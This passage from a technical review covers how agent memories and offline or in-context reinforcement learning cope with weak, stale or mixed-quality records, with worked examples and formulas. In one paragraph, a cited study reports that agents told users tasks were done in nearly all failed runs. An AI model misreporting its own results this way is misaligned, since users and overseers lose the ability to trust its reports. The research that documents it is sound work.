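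where the sums run over the tasks that retrieved $\tau$, $o_i$ is 1 if task $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved $\tau$ during that task. A trajectory that fewer than three tasks have retrieved gets the average success rate instead.

Five copies of the agent attempt the same training tasks and build separate memories. For each training task, the method then keeps the successful trajectory with the highest score. The table shows the success rates of a GPT-4o-mini agent on new tasks. In Wordcraft, the agent combines elements to make new ones.

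| Memory | ALFWorld | Database queries | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful trajectories added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best-scoring trajectory per task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Scoring, plus copying the best memory over the worst during training | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Simply storing successful trajectories produced most of the gain on ALFWorld, while scoring them made the most difference in Wordcraft. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that some successful trajectories mislead the agent because they contain bad decisions that did not prevent success. They also found that memories built by the same procedure could differ widely in quality, and attribute this partly to early trajectories influencing later ones.

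The agent retrieves six or ten trajectories at a time, so the score gives each one credit for the others' effects. It also favours trajectories that the agent retrieves for easy tasks. Comparing only trajectories that solved the same training task reduces this second bias.

### Whether the score itself goes stale

The outcomes $o_i$ came from whatever version of the agent was running at the time, so the score estimates how well past versions performed with the trajectory. Sarukkai and colleagues used one model throughout, so their results don't show what happens when the agent changes. But the formula has no term for the agent's version, so old successes would keep their full weight after a change.

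Suppose an agent has retrieved a trajectory for 20 tasks and succeeded at 18 of them, and then a change of tools makes the trajectory useless. If every later task that uses it fails, its score drops below one half only after 17 failures. A trajectory with three successes in three retrievals drops below one half after four. The records with the longest history of success therefore take the longest to lose their high scores. A low score can also become outdated. If the memory deleted a complicated route because the old model couldn't follow it, a new model that could follow it can no longer retrieve it.

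Giving recent outcomes more weight would help, but there is little evidence on how much more. In Anti-Persistence, the program that chooses among the four options halves the weight of an outcome after about 350 log entries. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, this gave 96.0% success on ALFWorld, compared with 88.7% without a discount. Halving the weight after about 70 entries gave only 87.3%. These tests also covered the choice between ways of using records, not between individual records.

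*RPMem* (2026) comes closer to testing a stale judgement. It stores memory as numerical parameters instead of text, and a trained gate controls how each new session changes them. Halfway through users' histories, the researchers replaced Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B but kept the old gate. Accuracy was 85.37% with the old gate and 91.37% with one trained for the new model. When they replaced Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B instead, the figures were 76.02% and 86.00%. The comparison runs used the new gate from the first session, so part of the difference may come from the sessions before the switch.

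### Memory after a change of tools or model

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested how an agent's records of its own successes affect it after a tool changes without warning. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The services accepted outdated requests but ignored the unknown field, so the agent could create an event without participants and still receive a normal reply.

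Six models attempted the same final tasks with no experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of an outdated version. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, they succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, they succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks without experience and 26% to 49% with outdated experience. The 49% came from cases where the agent's tool definition already listed the new field.

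The failure appeared with conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. With complete documentation, the agent told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. A memory that kept every run the agent reported as successful would have stored nearly all of these failures as good examples.

Changing the model has less consistent effects. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write notes on 48 invented histories, then answer questions from their own notes and from each other's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

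| Reader | Notes by Llama | Notes by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen | 33.9 | 47.2 |

Llama gained 9.9 points when it inherited Qwen's notes, while Qwen lost 13.3 points when it inherited Llama's. Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so the quality of the writer mattered more than whether the reader and writer matched. When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, switching writers changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The study used factual questions, so it doesn't show whether one model should copy another's actions.

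Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested models' actions in simulated banking conversations. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without a memory to 28.9% with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's rules. The rules came from verified solutions to the same set of tasks, so the test was much easier than applying another model's experience to new work. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

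Other studies disagree about how well memories transfer between models. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents improved with another model's memories, but less than with their own. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that direct transfer can lower performance, because a memory may mix useful knowledge with habits specific to the model that produced it. A memory may also omit habits that the old model relied on. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6-Astra always closed a robot's gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never recorded this step in its notes. The notes helped other models but didn't pass on this habit.

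These studies mostly exchange memories between different models. None of them follows one agent through several upgrades while it keeps adding to the same memory.

### Version labels, expiry and re-running old tasks

A version label could record the model, prompt and tools behind each trajectory, and the records in its context. An operator could then score each version separately and withdraw the records that a known tool change affects. In the Market Street example, the labels would also show that the new model had retrieved a slow trip before each of its 59 slow trips, so the company could delete these copies along with the originals.

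A version label doesn't show whether the difference between versions matters. *EA-Graph* (2026) addresses this for coding agents by linking each stored claim to the content that verified it and withdrawing the claim when it goes stale. A new model can't be compared this directly, because its label shows only that it is new. Labels may also have little effect if the agent has to act on them itself. Xu and colleagues found that announcing a tool update barely helped, and Chao and colleagues found that models could recognise an outdated memory without applying the update. It is therefore safer to have the retrieval program filter records by label before the agent reads them.

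Expiry works even when nobody knows what changed. If the route planner's memory keeps only the last ten trips, Market Street's share falls to half after about 20 trips instead of 320. This happens because the new model sometimes chooses a route without copying a stored one. A model that always copied would keep storing the old route under new dates, so the error would never expire. Expiry also removes useful records of rare situations, such as the winter floods.

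Re-running an old task with the current agent produces a record that reflects its present policy and has an up-to-date score. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a single successful task on the current version of a tool was enough for complete success on the next. But they checked each result and discarded failed attempts, and re-runs in ordinary use would need a similar check. The agent should also attempt the task without its old records, or the planner will copy Market Street four times out of five and store the result as new evidence. Some tasks, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated safely, and re-running a large memory would be expensive. A company with a limited budget could start with the records its agent retrieves most often, since these affect the most decisions.

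## How offline reinforcement learning handles mixed-quality histories

A company that can't re-run its old tasks can still train a new policy on its existing records, both good and bad. Training methods differ in how closely the new policy follows the behaviour policy, the one that produced the records. Imitation copies the behaviour policy, while the methods furthest from imitation use the records mainly to learn what each action leads to.

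For example, in one state, the old records show action A 80% of the time, with a return of 1, and action B 20% of the time, with a return of 3. The average return is 1.4, while a policy that always chose B would get 3.

### Imitation, with and without filtering

Imitation, or behavioural cloning, looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

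where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records. With enough data the result is the behaviour policy itself, which picks B 20% of the time. Rewards don't appear in the objective, so bad records count as much as good ones. If most of a company's drivers chose badly in some state, the new policy will usually choose badly there too.

A simple improvement is to rank the trajectories by return and imitate only the best. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) imitated the top 10% of trajectories on simulated robot tasks, and only those that reached the goal in mazes. In the one-state example, the top 20% of records are all choices of B. The top 50% contain every choice of B and some choices of A, so a policy that imitates them picks B only 40% of the time. A smaller fraction has a higher share of good choices but provides less data to learn from. Filtering also discards good steps in bad trajectories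 and keeps bad steps in good ones.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the trajectories but sample the better ones more often. They sort trajectories into bins by return and draw from bin $b$ with probability

$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{R^\star-\bar R_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the bin's share of the data, $\bar R_b$ its average return and $R^\star$ the best return on record. A small $\kappa$ concentrates the sampling on the best bins. A small $\lambda$ stops very common returns from dominating, while nearly empty bins still get less weight than full ones.

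### Return-conditioned learning

Return-conditioned learning uses every trajectory and predicts actions from the state and a target return. The Decision Transformer, which underlies Schmied and colleagues' retrieval system, works this way. RvS, from Emmons and colleagues, does the same with a small network that has no attention layers.

With unlimited data, the learned policy has an exact form, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive from Bayes' rule:

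$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(f\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(f\mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $f$ is the target, and $P_\beta(f\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the old policy went on to get $f$ after taking action $a$. The formula multiplies the old frequency of each action by how much that action raised the chance of the target. In the one-state example, a target of 3 always gives B and a target of 1 always gives A. For a target of 5, the formula is undefined because no record has that return, and the network's output is a guess.

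Nguyen and colleagues tested such guesses on a simulated walking robot. When the target exceeded every recorded return, RvS's performance stayed stable on data from medium and expert policies but fell quickly on a replay buffer in which most trajectories had scored low. The Decision Transformer's performance stayed stable on all three datasets, perhaps because its attention layers can ignore an implausible target. Its performance also fell when the researchers merged the target with the state so that the network couldn't ignore it, which supports this explanation. Their remedy combines the sampling rule above with a penalty for changing a good trajectory's actions when its target is inflated. It raised average scores by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

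An agent can also miss a target that lies within the recorded range. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) gave trained transformers one target for reward and another for safety cost. The actual safety cost was above the target in some tasks and well below it in others. Under several assumptions, including nearly deterministic transitions, they prove that the gap between target and result consists of a small bias and a random part that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories. They then tune the targets through cautious trials in the real environment, so the method is not purely offline.

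### Luck, coverage and joining

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy comes close to its target under three conditions:

- **Near determinism.** Each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the old policy reached the target return with probability at least $p$.
- **Consistency.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received.

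With rewards between 0 and 1 over $H$ steps, the average shortfall is then at most $\epsilon(1/p+2)H^2$. In a ten-step task with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 0.1$, that is 1.2 out of 10. If only one old trajectory in 100 reached the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum possible return and so guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, the policy is optimal if the target is the best achievable return and the data include it.

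If outcomes are random, the method can't distinguish a good choice from a lucky one. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 0.9, another yields 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the old policy chose each half the time. All the records with a return of 1 come from the second action, so a policy with a target of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Lowering the target to 0.9 fixes this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give another that no target fixes. It has two actions, a good one that yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one that does so with probability 0.1, and the old policy took the good one only 10% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the records with a return of 1, so a policy with a target of 1 chooses the good action only half the time, and a target of 0 does worse.

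Coverage can fail even when the environment has no randomness. In one of their examples, the better of two branches gives a reward of 1 at each step where the policy makes the right choice, which the old policy did 10% of the time. The worse branch gives 0.5 for a choice that the old policy made half the time. Middling returns mostly come from the worse branch, and only returns above $H/2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, indicate the better one. Recording such a return takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories, or ten billion for a 20-step task. Imitating the best trajectories has the same problem, but a method that learns from individual steps needs only enough examples of each step.

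The same thing happened when they trained networks to steer a point towards a goal, using records of a random walk. Return-conditioned learning did well when the reward grew smoothly towards the goal. But when a penalty zone surrounded the goal, a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved a positive return.

The remaining failure occurs when the good parts of a route lie in different trajectories. Suppose one driver starts at the depot, heads for a junction half the time and always turns the wrong way there, for a return of 0. Another starts in a suburb, passes through the same junction and turns the right way, for a return of 1. Together their logs contain a complete route from the depot to the reward, but no trajectory from the depot has a return of 1, so the formula is undefined there for a target of 1. Brandfonbrener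 and colleagues show that, in their version of this example, no choice of target makes the policy take the good route more than half the time.

Emmons and colleagues dispute that such joining always requires learning from individual steps. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze and few recorded trajectories are ideal, RvS beat every value-based method they considered when they conditioned it on the goal's location instead of the return. A trajectory that never reached the rewarded goal can still show how to reach the places it passed through, which makes much more of the data useful. They acknowledge that this approach requires knowing what the reward depends on. They also found that RvS was comparatively weak on data from random policies.

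### What the 2025 repair proves

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the consistency condition and set the target at each step to the highest return that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state. At the junction that return is 1, so the agent turns the right way even if it came from the depot. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this method does at least as well as any target that satisfies the consistency condition.

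The agent still heads for the junction only half the time, because the best recorded return from the depot is 0. Liu and colleagues therefore add a relabelling pass, which works backwards through each trajectory and replaces the return at each step with the reward plus the best recorded return from the next state. After one pass, a trip from the depot to the junction has a return of 1. They prove that $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions, again in deterministic environments. Random environments remain an open problem, since the highest return from a state may have been due to luck.

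The method performs less well in practice than the proof suggests. On two datasets from AntMaze's medium-sized maze, versions without relabelling or learned action values scored below 4 out of 100, barely above the standard return-conditioned methods. Adding learned action values raised the score to about 50 on one of these datasets. Liu and colleagues leave the other out of their comparison.

### Advantage-weighted imitation

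The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the average action of a given policy in the same state. Advantage-weighted imitation copies every record, but gives more weight to actions with a high advantage:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A^\beta(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s), \qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^\beta(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

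The formula on the right is the solution with unlimited data. A smaller $\eta$ makes the weights differ more. In the one-state example, A has an advantage of −0.4 and B an advantage of 1.6. At $\eta = 1$, a record of B counts 7.4 times as much as a record of A, and the policy picks B about 65% of the time. At $\eta = 0.5$, it picks B about 93% of the time.

Bad records therefore lose influence gradually instead of dropping out at a cut-off. The new policy can't choose an action that the old one never took, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever the weight. If $\eta$ is very small, a handful of records supply nearly all the weight, and the network may learn what happened by chance in them along with what was good. The advantage also has to be estimated, and if the estimate is simply the recorded return minus an average, a lucky gamble gets a large weight. The advantage in the formula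 is the one under the old policy, which matters once the policy has changed.

### Conservative Q-learning

The methods so far take their values, if they use any, from complete recorded trajectories. Bootstrapping instead estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, which automatically combines good steps from different trajectories. At the junction above, the second driver's records show that the right turn is worth 1, so heading for the junction is worth 1 for any driver.

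Ordinary Q-learning takes the value of the next state to be its highest estimated action value, which is dangerous with a fixed set of records. Suppose the one state also has an action C that nobody ever tried, and the network's guess for it is 10. The maximum selects this guess and passes it back to earlier states, and no trial ever corrects it. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty against such guesses:

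$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left[\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\right],$$

where $y$ is the bootstrapped estimate and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The logarithm pushes down high estimates, and the term after it pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. C has no records to support it, so its estimate keeps falling.

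B is also rare, and a strong penalty can push its estimate below A's. With only A and B available, we can calculate the minimum directly. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimates are 1.08 for A and 2.68 for B. At $\alpha = 1$ they are 1.39 and 1.44, and above about 1.07 A has the higher estimate. At $\alpha = 2$ they are 1.49 and 1.06, so a policy that picks the higher estimate always chooses A, the worse action. Without trials in the environment, it is hard to know which $\alpha$ is too high.

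### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning avoids unrecorded actions by never estimating their values. It fits a state value $V$ to the values of the recorded actions, but counts the errors unequally:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\!\left[\,\big|m-\mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The solution is the $m$-expectile of the action values. At $m = 0.5$ it is their ordinary mean, 1.4 in the one-state example. At $m = 0.9$, actions better than $V$ count nine times as heavily as actions worse than $V$, which gives

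$$0.9\times0.2\,(3-V)=0.1\times0.8\,(V-1), \qquad V\approx2.38.$$

At $m = 0.99$ the value is 2.92, close to the best recorded action. The method then trains $Q$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and learns its policy by advantage weighting with these values.

Changing $V$ multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the policy within this single state stays the same, with B still at 65% for $\eta = 1$ and 93% for $\eta = 0.5$. The change helps in earlier states, where a step that leads to this state is now worth 2.38 instead of 1.4. With a low $m$, the values still reflect bad old behaviour, whereas a high $m$ makes them depend on the few best actions, including any whose value the network has overestimated.

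Liu and colleagues point out that an expectile used as the target in return-conditioned learning can be a return that no record has. Here the expectile is 2.38, which matches no record, so the network has no data for that target. The 0.9 quantile is 3, a return that does occur.

### The same state with a lottery

The choice of method matters more if A's return depends partly on luck. Suppose A now returns 3 a third of the time and 0 the rest of the time, so its average is still 1. The table shows how often each method picks B with unlimited data.

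| Method | A always returns 1 | A returns 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20% | 20% |
| Imitation of the best 20% | 100% | 43% |
| Return-conditioned, target 3 | 100% | 43% |
| Advantage-weighted, raw returns, $\eta = 0.5$ | 93% | 43% |
| Advantage-weighted, average values, $\eta = 0.5$ | 93% | 93% |
| Conservative Q-learning, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning, $m = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.5$ | 93% | 93% |

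Of the records with a return of 3, 57% come from choosing A and getting lucky, so any method that looks for high individual returns mostly finds A. The other methods average A's outcomes before comparing the actions.

These figures assume perfect learning, and bootstrapping is often unstable in practice. On most of the standard datasets Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, implicit Q-learning and another bootstrapping method beat both imitation and return-conditioned learning. But on 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen with a robot hand, the Decision Transformer did best and the other bootstrapping method was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task, the bootstrapping methods recovered.

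### How returns go stale while the task stays the same

Suppose a driver gets a reward of 10 on a risky road if they handle the next step well and nothing otherwise, while a safe road always gives a reward of 5. The old policy handled that step well 20% of the time, so its trips on the risky road averaged 2. The new policy succeeds 90% of the time and would average 9 with the same roads and rewards. It should therefore take the risky road, but the old returns make the safe road look better.

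For example, this misleads a learner trained with advantage-weighted imitation. If the old policy took each road half the time, the risky road has an advantage of −1.5 and the safe road 1.5. At $\eta = 1$, the new policy takes the safe road 95% of the time. In the same round of training, it learns to handle the step on the risky road almost perfectly, because the good choice there has an advantage of 8 and the bad one −2. The new policy rarely takes the risky road, even though it has learned the skill that makes that road worth taking.

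No rule that uses only the first choice and the final return can correct this. A reader that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time have the same old log, so such a rule makes the same choice for both and is wrong for one of them. Setting a target of 10 would send both down the risky road.

Bootstrapping can correct it if the log records the next step separately. The records then show that the good choice pays 10 and the bad one nothing, and the learner can combine these values with its own probabilities:

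$$Q^\pi(\text{risky}) = 0.9\times10+0.1\times0 = 9.$$

For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, the same records give 2. This result depends on the payoffs of the old policy's actions, not on how often it chose them.

Implicit Q-learning estimates what a policy could achieve with the better recorded choices, without using the success rate of the agent reading the records. The estimate depends on $m$. The value after the risky road is 6.9 at $m = 0.9$, which beats the safe road, but only 3.7 at $m = 0.7$, which doesn't. If the agent also learns the next step from the same records, a high $m$ leads to the right choice. But an agent that has fixed weights and still fails 80% of the time should take the safe road.

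The correction also works only if the log records the difference between the good choice and the bad one. If the new policy succeeds through finer control that the log doesn't record, both policies appear to take the same action, and the bootstrapped value of the risky road stays at 2. The value also stays at 2 if the new policy uses a tool that didn't exist when the old one was driving. In both cases, only fresh trips can update it.

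### Stale data in 2026 training runs

Language model training now produces stale records within a single run. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them, and the learner moves ahead of the copy that produced its data. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) study this gap in *Regularized Score Centering*. The generating copy is periodically replaced by the latest version of the learner, so the setting isn't offline, but between replacements the learner trains on an older policy's responses.

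One example of the two-road problem comes from Crafter, a survival game. Gathering a resource may have little advantage under the old policy, which rarely uses it later, but a large advantage under the learner, which does use it. Earlier corrections adjust how much each recorded action counts, or remove the part of the update that comes from a state's overall value rather than from the choice of action. With either correction, the advantages still depend on how the old policy continued.

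Bai and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the old policy's action probabilities. In a simplified case they analyze, the best policy under this penalty has the same form as advantage-weighted imitation, the old policy multiplied by $\exp(A/\eta)$. The remedy is therefore to take a limited step using the old advantages, then replace the old policy and its records. The two-road example shows why the replacement matters. After one round, the policy takes the risky road only 5% of the time, but the new records show that it succeeds on those trips, and a second round at $\eta = 1$ raises the share to 88%.

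In their experiments on Countdown, a number puzzle, the unpenalised method was competitive when the intervals between replacements were short. At the longest interval, the penalised method with capped importance weights beat it by about 65 percentage points in reward on held-out problems. Scores from the stale copy could hide this decline, because that copy kept performing well while the learner got worse. A team that monitors only its training data would therefore notice the problem late.

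Across six agent tasks, the penalised method with capped weights had the highest average score on five and virtually tied with the best competitor on WebShop (74.80 against 74.81). On BabyAI it scored 9.9 times as high as the best competitor, but that competitor had solved fewer than 2% of the tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday applications, it scored 14.0% against 12.3%, with only three runs per method and a spread between runs of about 1.8 points. These comparisons support limiting how far a learner moves on stale advantages, but in all of them the learner could collect new data, which a company with only a fixed archive of old trips can't do.

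### Logged rewards and a changed goal

Every method here except plain imitation ranks behaviour by the logged rewards, so the better it exploits those rewards, the more it loses when they are out of date. If the company changes its scoring so that A's reward rises from 1 to 4 while B's stays at 3, the old log still records a reward of 1 for A. Plain imitation then picks B, now the worse action, 20% of the time, while advantage weighting at $\eta = 0.5$ picks it 93% of the time.

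Someone therefore has to relabel the rewards before training, as the delivery company could by rescoring its trips in kilometres, then recompute the returns and advantages and retrain any value estimates. Relabelling doesn't make the old policy better at the new goal, so complete trajectories with a high new return may be rare. In that case, bootstrapping has an advantage over filtering and return-conditioning because it can combine good parts of different trajectories.

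A policy can adapt to a new destination more easily if it was conditioned on goals from the start, as in the maze experiments of Emmons and colleagues. Training then treats each trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach the places it actually reached. If a van set out for the hospital but ended up at the pharmacy, its trajectory can still be used to learn the way to the pharmacy.

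## Training models to learn in context from weak data

A policy trained offline on one city's trips is of little use in another, so a delivery company that expands would have to train again. In-context reinforcement learning trains one model on records from many cities, so that it can learn a new city's roads from its context. Poor records can then do harm both in the model's training data and in its context.

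### Two starting points

Algorithm Distillation, a 2022 method, trains a model to imitate a learner instead of an expert. As Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns each training task from scratch, producing an ordered series of episodes called a learning history. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from a segment of that history. The segment must span several episodes because improvement is visible only across episodes. On a new task, the model fills its context with its own episodes and improves from one to the next, as the original algorithm did.

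DPT learns from answers instead of histories. For each training example, Lee and colleagues draw a task, a dataset $D$ of interactions with it, a separate query state $s$, and the best action $a^\star$ in that state. The model minimises

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s, D_j),$$

where $D_j$ holds the first $j$ interactions, so it practises with short and long contexts alike. The interactions can come from random choices, an expert or a learning algorithm. The labels are harder to get, since someone must know the best action in every training task. If nobody does, Lee and colleagues suggest running a sound learning algorithm on each task to find it.

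In the first test, DPT chose among five arms after reading records of up to 500 pulls by randomly generated policies. When the new records came from the same kind of policy as in training, it did as well as Thompson sampling, the bandit version of posterior sampling. It also beat picking the arm with the highest average reward, a method that can choose a worse arm after a few lucky pulls.

### Why the order of a learning history matters

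In Algorithm Distillation, the model learns from the change in the behaviour policy. Suppose the learner that produces the data takes the faster of two roads on 50% of its trips in the first month, then on 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in the next four. A model that reads the first four months in order can learn to take the faster road 90% of the time in the fifth. If someone shuffles the trips before training, the next trip is equally likely to come from any month, so the model's best prediction is close to a 70% chance of the faster road.

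Retrieval can cause a similar problem when the trained model is used. If a program retrieves only first-month trips, the context looks like the start of a learning history, and a model that has learned the pattern perfectly will take the faster road about 60% of the time, even if the memory also holds trips from the fifth month. If the program puts the fifth month before the first, the context shows a learner getting worse, which may be unlike anything in training. DPT's target doesn't depend on order in this way, because the same travel times identify the same roads in any order.

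Cutting a history short also turns the learner into an informed demonstrator, because a short segment from its fifth month omits the four months of experience it uses to choose roads. A model trained on such segments can learn to treat confident choices as evidence about the task, and it may later treat its own choices the same way.

### Estimating advantages in context

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduces the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), which is trained without optimal labels or complete learning histories. DIT learns to predict the recorded actions, with each one weighted by $\exp(\hat A/\eta)$, where $\hat A$ is the action's estimated advantage. Advantage-weighted imitation for a single task uses the same weighting.

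Advantages are hard to estimate because an action that is good in one task may be bad in another, and the records don't show which trajectories share a task. DIT trains two more transformers to estimate them. One predicts the return from a state, the other predicts it from a state and an action, and the difference between their predictions is the estimated advantage. Both also read the earlier steps of the same trajectory, with the return that followed each step, and use what they learned from other trajectories to interpret this history.

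The return from an earlier step could weaken the estimates because it includes all later rewards, and so already contains much of what the networks have to predict. If the previous reward was zero, the current return is the previous return divided by the discount factor. Both networks could learn to output that number, which would push the estimated advantage towards zero. The weighting did help in the experiments, so the networks must have learned more than this shortcut.

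Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement over the behaviour policy, assuming the true advantages are known. Averaged over tasks, the gain in return is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[C^D] \;-\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[C^A\sqrt{C^D/2}\right].$$

$C^D$ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities. $C^A$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage over the old one in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound guarantees an improvement if the advantages are small enough.

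With the experiments' settings, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, "small enough" is a strict condition. Suppose every state is like the earlier one-state example, where action A has an advantage of −0.4 and action B an advantage of 1.6. Weighting raises B's share from 20% to 65% and the discounted return by about 4.5. The bound, however, is about −15, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the advantages are a tenth as large, the bound is positive at 0.006, but B's share rises only to 23%. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only for corrections much smaller than those needed when learning from weak data.

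### How DIT compared with DPT

Dong and colleagues first tested DIT on bandits with 20 arms whose rewards depended on shared features. DIT matched standard bandit algorithms when it collected its own data. When given records from randomly generated policies, it chose better arms than Thompson sampling did, perhaps because it had learned during training how the arms were related. DPT, which had the optimal labels, did slightly better.

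In Dark-Room, the grid with an invisible goal, the training trajectories earned less than 30% of the optimal reward. DIT started below DPT and Algorithm Distillation on new goals but overtook both within 40 episodes. On two robot control tasks, DIT beat Algorithm Distillation but not DPT, which led by more on the harder task of moving a robot hand to a target.

In a Miniworld test, where the agent sees a room through a camera, the researchers removed one of DPT's advantages by giving it optimal labels only for states that appeared in the records. They expected DPT's performance to be an upper limit for DIT, but DPT struggled when it had to collect its own data, while DIT gradually improved.

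These records were weak on average but included some good actions. In Dark-Room and Miniworld, the researchers mixed optimal actions into random ones so that the data would cover good behaviour. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that DIT needs behaviour policies that earn reasonable rewards and is very unlikely to find near-optimal actions from random trajectories alone.

### Learning values in context

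Value-based methods depend less on the recorded actions being good. Tarasov and colleagues kept the transformer from Algorithm Distillation but trained it to estimate action values instead of predicting the next action. They compared the methods on more than 150 datasets, mostly learning histories from grid worlds and simulated robots, and varied the number of tasks, the number of histories per task and the stage of learning.

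Across the grid-world datasets, conservative Q-learning scored 28.8% higher than Algorithm Distillation on new goals, implicit Q-learning 23.7% higher and ordinary Q-learning 16.6% higher. The score measures performance over 100 episodes relative to an expert. All three methods did about equally well on the goals they had trained on, so the two cautious methods, conservative and implicit Q-learning, beat ordinary Q-learning only on new goals. The gains over Algorithm Distillation may be understated, since it received more tuning.

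In the small version of Dark-Room, however, Algorithm Distillation slightly outperformed the two cautious methods when training covered 20 or 40 goals with one history each. In the larger version, ordinary Q-learning beat them. Tarasov and colleagues also removed the order of the learning histories, and the cautious methods generally handled this better than ordinary Q-learning.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, by Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), makes the role of the context explicit. Their Q-Target Pretrained Transformer (QTPT) minimises

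$$\Big(Q(x_t,a_t)-\big[r_t+\max_{a'}Q(x_{t+1},a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $x_t$ contains the whole history and the current state. Since the next history includes whatever the agent has just learned, the value of an action can include the value of information. In the earlier problem with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other, listening costs 1 and leads to a history in which the right door is worth 10. Listening is therefore worth 9, while opening a door at random is worth −45. QTPT can learn this if the records contain enough listening. DPT can't, because its expert labels never include listening.

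Value learning can still go wrong if the demonstrator had hidden knowledge. Suppose an expert knows which of two doors hides the gold and always opens that one. In the expert's records, every opened door gave a reward of 10. A network trained on them learns that both doors are worth 10, and an agent using it opens one at random. Records from people who guessed would have been better training data, since they show that a first guess averages −45. Lin, Xiong and colleagues exclude such experts by defining a policy as a rule that depends only on the history and current state.

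The guarantee for tasks with several steps includes an error term that scales as $\sqrt{L}\,T^2 n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $T$ their length. $L$ is larger when the data rarely cover some of the necessary histories and actions, but it doesn't depend on whether the recorded actions earned high rewards. Halving this term takes 16 times as many trajectories. In controlled tests, QTPT did much better than a matched model that predicted the actions of random policies. That model was trained without optimal labels, so the comparison doesn't show that QTPT would beat DPT trained on good labels.

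### Writing a value into the context

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, return to imitating learning histories but record how good the learner was at each stage. They save versions of a learning algorithm as it improves, measure each version's average return and attach that average to every step the version took. The model learns to predict both the action and the average return. In use, it adds its predicted return to the context after each step and can use it in later predictions.

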